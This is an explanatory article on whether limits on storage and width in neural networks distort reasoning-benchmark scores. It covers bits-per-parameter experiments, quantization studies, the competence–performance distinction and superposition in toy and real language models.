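# Do capacity limits in neural networks distort measurements of reasoning ability?

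## What a reasoning score measures and what capacity means

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It stores everything it has learned in its weights, a finite set of numbers that developers adjust during training. Researchers measure how well a model reasons by giving it a set of problems and counting the correct answers. A low score may mean that the model reasons badly, but it may also mean that the network had no room to store what the problems require, or that it packs so much into the same internal signals that one item interferes with another. Whether such limits distort reasoning scores, and by how much, is an open question. The answer matters in practice because more room would fix a storage shortage but wouldn't help a model that never learned the procedure.

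The question has no founding paper and no settled name. It draws on information theory (how much a network can memorise), interpretability research (how networks represent things internally), complexity theory (what a network can compute in a fixed number of steps) and psychology (what a test measures). The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also separates these topics, covering written reasoning steps in one chapter, overlapping representations fifteen chapters later, and the gap between ability and behaviour in a chapter on cognition.

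### Weights, activations, layers and width

Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, the training program assigns a penalty of −log₂ p, which is one bit when p is 1/2 and about ten bits when p is 1/1000. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Kearns (2026) recounts in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that prediction improves smoothly, following a power law, when developers increase the number of weights, the amount of text and the amount of computation in the right proportions.

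That penalty has no term for reasoning. A network learns a procedure such as long addition only to the extent that it makes the next token easier to predict, or because developers later reward correct answers directly. The training signal is what the data and the objective reward a network for learning, and how often and how strongly they do so.

Weights, also called parameters, stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers that the network computes anew for each input. The network holds a list of activations for every token, and the length of that list is the network's width. A layer is one round of computation that combines the list with information from earlier tokens, multiplies by tables of weights, and adds the result back to the list. If we ignore the earlier tokens, the update is h′ = h + F(h), where h is the list entering the layer, F(h) is the result that the layer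 adds, and h′ is the list passed to the next layer. After the last layer, the network converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

In a network with a width of 4,096, a single square table has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million. Each layer has several tables and a model has dozens of layers, so the weights number in the billions, while the activations for one token at one layer number only a few thousand. A network can therefore have plenty of room for long-term storage but little room for the intermediate results of its computation.

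### From a set of problems to a score

A benchmark is a standard set of problems with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and broke each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only when the answer agrees with the key. About 81% of the benchmarks in the review used exact matching at least in part. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

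A reasoning score is usually the share of correct answers, which can include correct guesses. On a test with four options per question, blind guessing earns 25% on average. A model that solves a share s of the problems and guesses at the rest has an expected score of s + (1 − s)/4, so a score of 40% corresponds to solving only 20% of the problems.

In *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It*, Radha and Goktas (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a multiple-choice test and varied the position of the correct option. They then fitted a statistical model that divides GPT-4o-mini's answers into reasoning, memorisation and guessing, and concluded that accuracy often overstates reasoning. The division depends on their assumption that the model is reasoning if it still answers correctly when the correct option moves, but a model that had memorised the answer's wording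 would presumably do the same. "Capacity" in the title means ability, not how much a model can hold.

A confound is a factor other than the ability being measured that changes the score and can be mistaken for that ability. Some confounds raise scores, as when test questions have leaked into the training text, while others lower them. Bean and colleagues note that 21% of the benchmarks require a particular output format, which can be hard for a model to produce, and that missing knowledge is hard to separate from weak reasoning in commonsense tests.

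Suppose a test asks how many legs are in a jar that holds one spider and two ants. The answer is 8 + (2 × 6) = 20. Model A can do the arithmetic but has stored the wrong fact, that a spider has six legs, so it answers 18. Model B has both leg counts right but lacks the rule that each count must be multiplied by the number of animals, so it adds eight and six and answers 14. Exact matching gives both models zero, so the score doesn't distinguish the wrong fact from the missing rule.

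Adding the sentence "a spider has eight legs" to the question separates models A and B, since A now answers 20 and B still answers 14. For whole benchmarks, Bean and colleagues similarly recommend testing the required knowledge directly, then adjusting the score so that missing knowledge does not count as bad reasoning. Model B needs a further check. If it answers 20 when allowed to write out its working, it already had the rule but could not apply it in a direct answer.

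Neither check shows why Model A lacks the fact. Its weights may have been full, or its training text may have hardly ever mentioned spiders' legs, and it would give the same wrong answer, 18, in either case.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive science has long distinguished between lacking a procedure and failing to express it. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. Memory limits, distraction and slips of the tongue impair performance without changing competence. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives two examples. English speakers get lost in a sentence with clauses nested inside clauses because they run out of working memory, even though they know the grammar. If they also fail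 to follow a Mandarin sentence because they know no Mandarin, they lack the competence itself.

The distinction is useful when researchers can remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Firestone recalls that babies drop toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet stare longer at an object that floats without support. They have the expectation but lack the motor control to act on it. A chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky provides a contrasting case. Researchers suspected that a chimpanzee's vocal tract might prevent speech, so they taught Nim sign language. He still did not acquire its syntax, which suggests that he lacked the competence.

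Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction between performance and competence for language models without relying on a human notion of knowledge. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They criticise researchers for doubting that high scores show competence while accepting low scores as evidence that it is lacking.

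In one of their examples, an experimenter can test a model's grammar by asking which of two sentences is better English, or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because the explicit question also tests whether the model can judge grammar on request. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point to a simpler obstacle. Models have often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", but the word may reach the network as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", which give it no direct access to the letters.

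With enough ingenuity, anyone can excuse any failure as a problem of performance rather than ability. A dispute over letter puzzles illustrates the danger. Webb and colleagues reported that language models match or beat people at analogies such as "ABC becomes ABE, so MNO becomes what?" When Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet, scores fell, and they inferred that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models do badly. Whether this excuses the failure depends on whether counting is part of the ability or a separate skill that the scrambled puzzles also require.

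Millière and Rathkopf argue that a demand is an obstacle when the failure arises in parts of the system that do not contribute to its normal successes. This criterion is sensible, but applying it requires looking inside the network. Where nobody has done so, a claim that an obstacle caused a low score is credible only if removing the obstacle restores the score.

### Four things called capacity

Papers use "capacity" for at least four limits, apart from its everyday sense of ability.

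| Sense of "capacity" | What sets the limit | What a shortage would do |
|---|---|---|
| Bits stored in the weights | Number of weights and the training procedure | Some facts or procedures never get stored |
| Features held at once in a layer | Width | Features share directions and disturb one another |
| Computing steps | Number of layers, and tokens written before the answer | The computation stops before the inference is complete |
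| Items held in the prompt | How many items of the current text the network can keep apart | Earlier items drop out or get mixed up |

Whether capacity limits distort reasoning scores is mainly a question about the network's weights and features. Storage capacity is the most information, in bits, that a network of a given kind can hold in its weights under a given training procedure. Dividing it by the number of trainable weights gives bits per parameter. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, the error that one active feature introduces when another is read.

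These two limits fall on different sides of Chomsky's line. If the weights had no room for a procedure, the model lacks the competence, and no rewording of the question will bring it out. If the procedure is there but overlapping features garble its inputs, the failure looks more like one of performance, and a cleaner input or a small adjustment might repair it. (One could object that a network's overlaps are as much a part of it as its knowledge, so that "ideal conditions" without them describe some other network.)

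Not every conflict inside a network is interference in this sense. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Nanda and colleagues on a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network had already formed a general method for the task, but memorised answers kept its test score low until further training removed them. The general method and the memorised answers were competing to produce the output, which can happen without any features sharing directions.

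The number of computing steps and the number of items in the prompt can also affect a reasoning score, and their effects are easily mistaken for a lack of capacity. Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, can answer directly or in a "thinking" mode that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that the model scored 68.4% with thinking and 54.6% without it on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Both modes use the same weights and width, so the model had enough stored information for the higher score even when it answered directly. However, the comparison does not separate the benefit of extra computing steps from the benefit of writing down partial results.

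Comparisons between small and large models are harder to interpret because size changes several things together. Doubling a network's width quadruples the number of entries in every square weight matrix, so the network can store more and also has more directions for its features. Developers usually add layers as well. Statistical analysis of the scores may not separate these effects. Kearns examined methods that infer a few underlying abilities from many benchmark results, and found that the inferred abilities tend to become proxies for the number of weights. Kearns's own model, which treats size as a separate factor that influences ability, fitted the data better and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately. Even so, a correlation between size and reasoning scores is weak evidence for a storage limit in particular.

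### Reasoning scores in late 2026

The strongest models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on 6 October 2026, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Later that month, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

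A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Aaronson (2026) noted that day, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs that Saturday, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

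This makes it hard to argue that networks of this general kind lack the capacity to reason. But a 17-million-line proof exists as text outside the network, so it is poor evidence of what a network can work out internally before it writes anything. Weak scores therefore matter mostly in narrower areas, such as latent reasoning, which takes place inside the network without written steps, and compositional tests, which require a model to combine things it handles well separately. The standard compositional test is a two-hop question such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?"

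Limited capacity is most plausible in small models, but their scores are also the least safe to take at face value. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared easier and harder ways of testing the same abilities, including analogical reasoning and grammatical judgement. The harder formats lowered scores, especially for models with fewer parameters and less training data. Part of what looks like limited capacity in a small network may therefore be difficulty with the form of the question.

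## The view that models run out of storage

A network with W weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) possible settings, so it can record at most that many different sets of facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), a paper on how the blocks inside language models store facts, derives the limit by counting. If each of K names can go with any of V values, there are V^K possible sets of facts. A network able to learn any of these sets needs at least V^K settings, so bW ≥ K log₂ V. Recording the birth cities of a million people, with 200 possible cities, therefore takes at least 7.6 million bits, or about 478,000 weights of 16 bits.

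The argument that finite storage lowers reasoning scores starts from this limit. Developers train models on far more text than the weights could hold word for word, so training keeps whatever lowers the prediction penalty most and leaves out the rest. On this view, if a reasoning problem requires a fact or rule that training left out, the model fails, however well it combines what it has stored. A larger model trained the same way would succeed. To judge the argument, we need to know how much a weight holds in practice, whether real models are full, and whether reasoning tests require what the models leave out.

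### Counting the bits in a network

Training never finds most of the possible weight settings, so researchers measure storage capacity by experiment. They train a network on facts made up at random, which it has to store individually because it cannot infer one from another. They then use its predictions to calculate how many bits it has stored. Suppose each fact assigns a person to one of 200 cities. With a uniform guess, identifying the city takes log₂ 200, or 7.6, bits. If the trained network gives the correct city a probability of 0.9, identifying it takes only 0.15 bits, so the weights must store the other 7.5. Adding up these differences over all the facts gives the information stored. As researchers repeat the experiment with more facts, this total rises until the weights are full, then levels off at the storage capacity.

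Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this with invented biographies. Each person had a name from a pool of 160 million, a pronoun, and a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A program wrote these up in English using 50 sentence templates per attribute, so the same facts kept appearing in new words. There are about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ combinations of attributes, which makes 47.6 bits per person in addition to the name. For N people and P weights, the number of bits per parameter is

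R = N × [(log₂ N₀ − p₁) + (47.6 − p₂)] / P

where N₀ is the 160 million possible names, p₁ is the average penalty in bits on a name, and p₂ is the average penalty on a person's attributes. A perfect model has p₂ = 0. Its p₁ is still log₂ N, because it knows which N people exist but not whose biography comes next. With 10 million people, each name therefore adds 4 bits, and the whole set comes to 516 million bits.

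The models resembled GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3, regardless of depth or width. Models recalled nearly all the facts if storing them took no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. These models could also use the stored facts to answer questions. After Allen-Zhu and Li trained them a little further on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half. Only models right at the limit did noticeably worse on this test, by a factor of about 1.2.

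*How much can language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) gives a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues separate the information a model stores about its particular training examples from the information it stores about the process that generated them. Random data has no pattern to learn, so everything a model learns from it is memorisation. They studied hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters.

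### Why the figures differ

The two studies count different things. A network trained on biographies must also learn English grammar and the sentence templates, but Allen-Zhu and Li count only the names and attributes it learns, whereas the study that used random data counts every token. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that capacity dropped slightly when each person had a single fixed biography, which they attribute to the network using some of its storage for sentence structure.

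Training and architecture also change the result, as their other experiments show.

| Condition | Effect on bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | About 2 |
| 100 exposures to each fact | About 1 |
| 100 exposures, LLaMA or Mistral design | Up to 1.3 times lower than GPT-2 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits after training | No loss |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits after training | Falls to about 0.7 |
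| 32 "experts" per layer, few of them active at a time | 1.3 times lower at 1,000 exposures |
| 100 exposures, with seven-eighths of the text junk | 20 times lower than without junk |

The LLaMA and Mistral designs fell behind only when training was short. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the gap to a type of layer that is harder to train, and the gap had almost disappeared at 1,000 exposures. The definition of storage capacity includes the training procedure because of differences like these.

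### A model with seven billion weights

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion weights can store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes, which is an eighth of the 14 gigabytes the weights occupy at 16 bits each. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 25 billion bits. Even at the lower figure, it can store the attributes of about 294 million invented people.

Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They put those sources at 20.5 billion words, which implies less than 0.7 bits of new knowledge per word. That rate is plausible, but they did not measure it. The figure of 14 billion assumes each fact appears about 1,000 times in training. If facts appear only 100 times, the same model holds about 7 billion bits.

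This storage capacity looks smaller next to a real training set. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) reports that Apertus, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, it can store about a thousandth of a bit per token. Much of that text is repetitive, so the ratio alone doesn't prove a shortage. However, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. A 7-billion-parameter model may therefore have room for an encyclopedia's worth of common knowledge, but not for the many obscure facts beyond it.

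### Missing facts

A storage limit can lower a reasoning score most simply by leaving out a fact that the problem needs, such as the number of legs on a spider. Li tested how factual recall depends on model size, using 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The hardest cover facts such as the founding year of a little-known institution or the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Size alone accounted for 91% of the variance in scores.

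Some of the models in the sample are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. Their scores followed the total number of weights more closely than the number in use. This suggests that recall depends more on storage than on the amount of computation.

Li's selection of questions probably strengthens the relation with size. A question entered a tier only if one reference model answered it and the next smaller one did not. Li also discarded the roughly 15% of questions on which a smaller reference model succeeded and a larger one failed. SimpleQA, a factual test Li did not design, shows a similarly close relation, but for only ten models.

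Even on a purely factual test, a model may score low on facts it has stored. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 72.6%. On the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the older model. Li attributes most of the gap to these refusals and treats the scores of models that often decline to answer as lower bounds on their factual knowledge.

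### Rules crowded out by facts

Facts might also use up the capacity that a model needs to learn a rule. A rule that helps with only a few documents barely lowers the prediction loss, and millions of separate facts compete with it for the same weights.

In the junk-data experiment in the table, the junk mainly slowed learning, which is a problem with the training signal rather than with storage. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with junk biographies of 100 million people, most of whom never appeared more than once. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models had stored 20 times less from the useful biographies than they did without the junk. They had also learned almost nothing about the junk people, so the junk cannot have filled the weights. With 1,000 exposures, most of the loss disappeared. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography cut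 the 20-fold loss at 100 exposures to a twofold one, although it added no capacity.

The experiment also makes facts compete with other facts, and rules may behave differently. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until they are full, then memorise individual examples less as they begin to generalise. If that holds for reasoning, limited capacity could lead a network to learn rules, because one rule takes less space than the many examples it covers. Only experiments that train a model on facts and rules together can show whether the two compete.

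### The same knowledge stored several times

A model with enough room for every fact could still waste space on duplicates. For example, it might learn the same fact separately from English and Swahili texts. Answering some two-hop questions may even require a second copy of a fact in a later layer.

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, tested an extreme version of this situation by giving a network up to eight copies of its vocabulary, so that the same English text could appear in eight codes with no tokens in common. A network that treated the codes as equivalent could learn English once and reuse it. Instead, in models from about 1 million to 1 billion weights, learning slowed and the final penalty rose as they added codes. With eight codes, a model of 42 million weights needed five times as many training steps to reach the same penalty.

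A shared solution existed, but ordinary training did not find it. When Howe and Wingate gave the copies of each token identical starting values, the penalty disappeared, even though training could still make those values diverge. Showing the network translations between codes rarely helped, although the network learned to translate almost perfectly.

In a second experiment, Howe and Wingate trained a 35-million-weight model on facts about 15,000 invented people. The model recalled 83.8% of the facts when trained only on biographies. When they added the same facts as questions and answers, with separate tokens for the two formats, recall in the biography format fell to 51.5%. With shared tokens it fell to 18.8%, while recall in the question format stayed near 100%. They interpret this as the two formats competing for limited capacity.

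It seems unlikely that the network ran out of storage capacity in bits. If each person's profile holds about as much information as those in Allen-Zhu and Li, roughly 60 bits including the name, all 15,000 come to less than a million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the network should hold about 70 million. Even two copies of every profile would fit easily, unless the profiles were much richer. Howe and Wingate say they do not commit to a particular notion of capacity, and they warn that the effect may disappear in larger models. More likely, training favoured the easier format and neglected the other.

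Larger models seem to keep facts partly separate by the type of question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If the model kept one shared copy of each fact, it should have been able to retrieve a fact it knew in one format in every other format it had mastered. It failed to do so in 47.9% of the cases they could test. The rate was 50.3% for a model with 32 billion weights, so greater size did not remove the problem.

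Elhelo and colleagues then searched four other models for small groups of internal components that mattered for one fact in one format. In one set of tests on OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a group cut accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. The search rewarded groups with exactly this pattern, so the result shows that such groups exist but not that all of a fact's storage is divided this way. They suggest that separate encodings may use extra capacity, but they did not measure how much or show that the groups are full duplicates.

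Encoding the same fact separately for different question formats can lower a reasoning score even when the model has storage to spare, because the model may have the fact but fail to retrieve it for a particular kind of question. Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning, partly overcomes this problem. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, switching off the components for the format being tested reduced the accuracy of direct answers by 20% to 72%, but that of written reasoning by only 12% to 30%. Switching off the components for a different format hurt written reasoning more than direct answers. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that writing out the steps lets the model use what it stored for other formats.

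### Procedures compress and facts do not

If storage limited reasoning in the way it limits factual recall, models of a fixed size would improve slowly at both. Li compared the two, starting from the Densing Law, a published trend in which capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. Li regressed the factual scores of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on release date and the logarithm of model size. At constant size, the law predicts a gain of about 1.3 percentage points per month, but the actual gain was 0.13 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

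Reasoning scores followed a very different pattern. On GPQA, the test of graduate-level science, models of constant size gained about 2 points per month, or 24 in a year. Li explains the difference by dividing a model's parameters into those for facts, those for procedures and those for language. Better training can fit a procedure into fewer weights, since one method covers many cases. A model can't work out the founding year of an obscure museum from other knowledge, so it has to store the year, and better training doesn't reduce the space it takes up.

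If newer models do much better with the same number of weights, the older ones had enough storage to do better too. This counts against a storage explanation of failures in pure reasoning, where the question supplies every fact. Part of the gain on GPQA probably comes from chain of thought, and some may come from leaked test questions, but neither adds storage. A defender of the storage view could reply that older training methods made models store procedures so inefficiently that they did run out of space. That is possible, but better training would then be the remedy, and a bigger network would only compensate for poor training.

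The part of the comparison about factual knowledge is more reliable than the individual scores. In an outside check, Sturb and LawrenceC found that estimates of the size of closed models depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers, and Li removed the penalty in response. The flat trend over time does not depend on those estimates.

### Whether real models are full

The weakest premise of the storage view is that real pretrained models have run out of room. Researchers can't check this by counting bits, as in the biography experiments, because nobody knows how much information real text contains. They have to rely on indirect signs, most commonly the damage from quantization, which rounds each weight to fewer bits. A network that is full should lose more information to rounding than one with spare capacity.

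Several studies found the pattern one would expect if networks fill up. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues reported that rounding does more damage the more text a model was trained on relative to its size. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found the same for networks that use 4-bit numbers during training, with error shrinking as models grow and rising with the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reported that at low precision, more data makes a model worse beyond a certain point. Models that are larger or have finer weights reach that point later.

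Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues dispute that interpretation for models rounded after training. They measured the damage from rounding at hundreds of checkpoints from six open training efforts, with models of up to 32 billion weights. One of these models, SmolLM3, has 3 billion weights and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens with a constant learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights. After an early rise, the damage hardly changed until the developers lowered the learning rate at the end of training, when it rose sharply. If the weights had been filling up, the damage should have grown steadily as the model trained on more text.

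Their controlled experiment supports this. They trained a network with 160 million weights on between 10 and 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run, and the damage from rounding was about the same every time. They argue that earlier studies attributed to data an effect of the learning rate. In a network with 70 million weights, the damage did grow somewhat with more data, so very small models may behave differently. Their criticism also does not directly apply to networks that use low precision throughout training. Still, damage from rounding is a poor gauge of how full a model is, because it depends so much on the training schedule.

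Other work on low precision shows that networks use little of each weight. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) trained models with weights of different precision and estimated how much each weight contributed to prediction. The fitted formula values a weight of P bits at 1 − exp(−P/3.32) of a full-precision weight. A weight that takes 1.25 bits, including overhead, is worth about 31% of a full one, and one that takes 4.25 bits is worth 72%. With memory held constant, a model of 31 billion 1-bit weights did better at generating answers than one of 4 billion 16-bit weights. The extra bits in a 16-bit weight therefore add little, which fits a storage capacity of a few bits per parameter. However, the formula describes prediction quality and does not show whether a given model has used up its capacity.

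*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much information a model's activations carry about the input and about the text that follows. In OLMo2-7B, both amounts rose at first during training. The activations then slowly lost information about the input that did not help prediction, and approached the theoretical limit of efficient compression. Models with fewer than 7 billion weights did this poorly late in training. The study measures activations, not storage in the weights, so it does not show that small models lack storage.

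The best sign that models run out of storage may be Li's finding that newer models recall no more facts than older ones of the same size, even though training sets have grown. Amber, an open model from 2023 with 7 billion weights, was trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, and Apertus, a model of similar size, was trained on 15 trillion two years later. The weights may have no room for more facts, but the extra text may also have contained few new mentions of obscure ones. Li found that recall depends strongly on how much people read and write about a subject, and cites work by Chang and colleagues in which models with 7 billion weights learned facts more effectively than models with 1 billion. Larger models may therefore recall more obscure facts because they need fewer mentions to learn them, even if smaller models still have room.

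## The view that overlapping features corrupt computation

A model may have stored every fact and rule that a problem requires and still fail because overlapping features in its activations (superposition) interfere with one another. On this view, the interference does little harm in a simple lookup but builds up when each step uses the result of the last, so reasoning suffers more than recall. A wider network trained on the same data would then reason better, even if the narrower one had spare capacity in its weights.

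Most of the theory comes from networks small enough for researchers to know every feature in them. (In research on latent reasoning, "superposition" can also mean holding several candidate thoughts at once, a separate idea that Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) test in *The Illusion of Superposition?*)

### From dropping features to overlapping them

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of n features through a layer of width m, where m is smaller than n, and then recover the list. Each feature is a number that is usually zero and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The more often it is zero, the sparser it is. The network gives feature i a direction W_i, which is a list of m numbers, and adds up the directions in proportion to the features' values:

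h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

The network recovers feature i by computing ReLU(W_i·h + b_i). The product W_i·h measures how far h extends along W_i, b_i is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Training penalises the squared difference between the original and recovered values, more heavily for more important features.

The network keeps only the m most important features and gives each its own dimension if it has no ReLU, or if most features are active most of the time. As the features become sparser, a network with the ReLU begins to keep more than m of them and lets their directions overlap, starting with the less important ones.

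In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain the shift with two features in one dimension. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The network could store the first feature and always output 0 for the second, which gives an expected squared error of p. Or it could store the difference x₁ − x₂, and read a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second. This fails only when both features are 1, because they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both. That happens with probability p² and makes two outputs wrong, so the expected squared error is 2p².

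Overlapping two features therefore produces less error than dropping one whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.01, it cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. But a network that overlaps the features always gets their combination wrong, and this error persists through training because the combination is rare.

The amount of training data also affects what a network's directions represent. Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023) reports that the same toy models stored individual training examples in superposition when trained on small datasets, but stored features when trained on larger ones. A network whose directions are full of memorised examples might seem too narrow when it actually needs more data.

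### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained a network of width two on five equally important, sparse features, and it arranged the feature directions as a regular pentagon. If each direction has length one, neighbours are 72° apart and have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.309. The other pairs are 144° apart and have a dot product of cos 144° = −0.809.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of the width each feature gets:

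C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

The sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature that overlaps with no other has C_i = 1, a whole dimension. In the pentagon, every feature has two neighbours and two more distant partners, so

C_i = 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 1 / 2.5 = 0.4

The five shares add up to 2, the width of the layer, which is the most they can ever add up to. Scherlis and colleagues show that the loss is lowest when this limited total is allocated where it helps most. Very important features get a whole dimension each, unimportant ones get nothing, and those in between may share. The formula describes only the geometry. It does not count bits or measure how accurately the network can read a feature.

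The table shows what the pentagon's readout returns when the active features have the value 1 and the offset is zero. The features are numbered in order around the pentagon.

| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0.309 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309 | 1.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0 | 0 |
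| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one active feature, the only errors are two readings of 0.309, which a small negative offset can remove. With features 1 and 3 active, the network reads feature 2, which is absent, three times as strongly as either feature that is present. An offset large enough to remove the reading for feature 2 would also remove the readings for features 1 and 3. With all five active, the directions cancel out, so no decoder could distinguish the result from an empty input.

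### How noise grows with the number of active features

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so each pair of features can overlap far less than in the pentagon. Two random unit vectors in a layer of width m have an average overlap of zero, with a variance of 1/m. If k features are active with strength 1, the reading of any one of them is 1 plus noise from its overlaps with the other k − 1, and this noise has a variance of (k − 1)/m. An inactive feature picks up noise from all k active ones, which has a variance of k/m.

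Suppose a layer of width 4,096 represents 100,000 features, of which 100 are active. The noise on an inactive feature has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. If the next layer treats any feature that reads above 0.5 as active, and the noise is roughly Gaussian, about 70 inactive features will pass by chance along with the 100 active ones. About 1,200 will pass at half the width, and fewer than one at double the width. Nobody knows how many features are active in a real model, but the example shows how sharply errors can rise once a layer is too narrow.

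The number of active features matters much more than the number the layer can represent. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that for random directions, a width proportional to k log n is enough to read any given combination of k active features out of n with high probability. This width grows in proportion to k but only logarithmically with n, so doubling the total number of features barely changes it.

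This noise is more likely to disrupt a computation with several steps than a single lookup. In a lookup, noise matters only if it makes a wrong answer score higher than the right one. To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" without written steps, a network has to represent the mother and then use that representation to find her boss. If interference corrupts the representation of the mother, the network looks up the wrong person's boss, however well it has stored both facts. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step computation succeeds only 82% of the time. The network may also have to keep earlier results active while it works on later ones, which raises k and adds noise to every other reading.

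### Width and prediction loss in real models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined how much a network's width matters for prediction. They used a version of the toy model in which some features occur more often than others, and adjusted its training to control how many features it represented. When features overlapped little, most of the loss came from dropped features, and the effect of extra width depended on how common those features were. When the network represented nearly all features, the loss fell in proportion to 1/m, where m is the width, for a wide range of feature frequencies. This happens because the squared overlap between two directions is typically about 1/m.

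Liu and colleagues then studied four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and took its direction from the output head, the table of weights that converts the final activations into token probabilities. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The prediction loss fitted a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04. According to this fit, doubling the width cuts the size-dependent part of the loss by about 47%.

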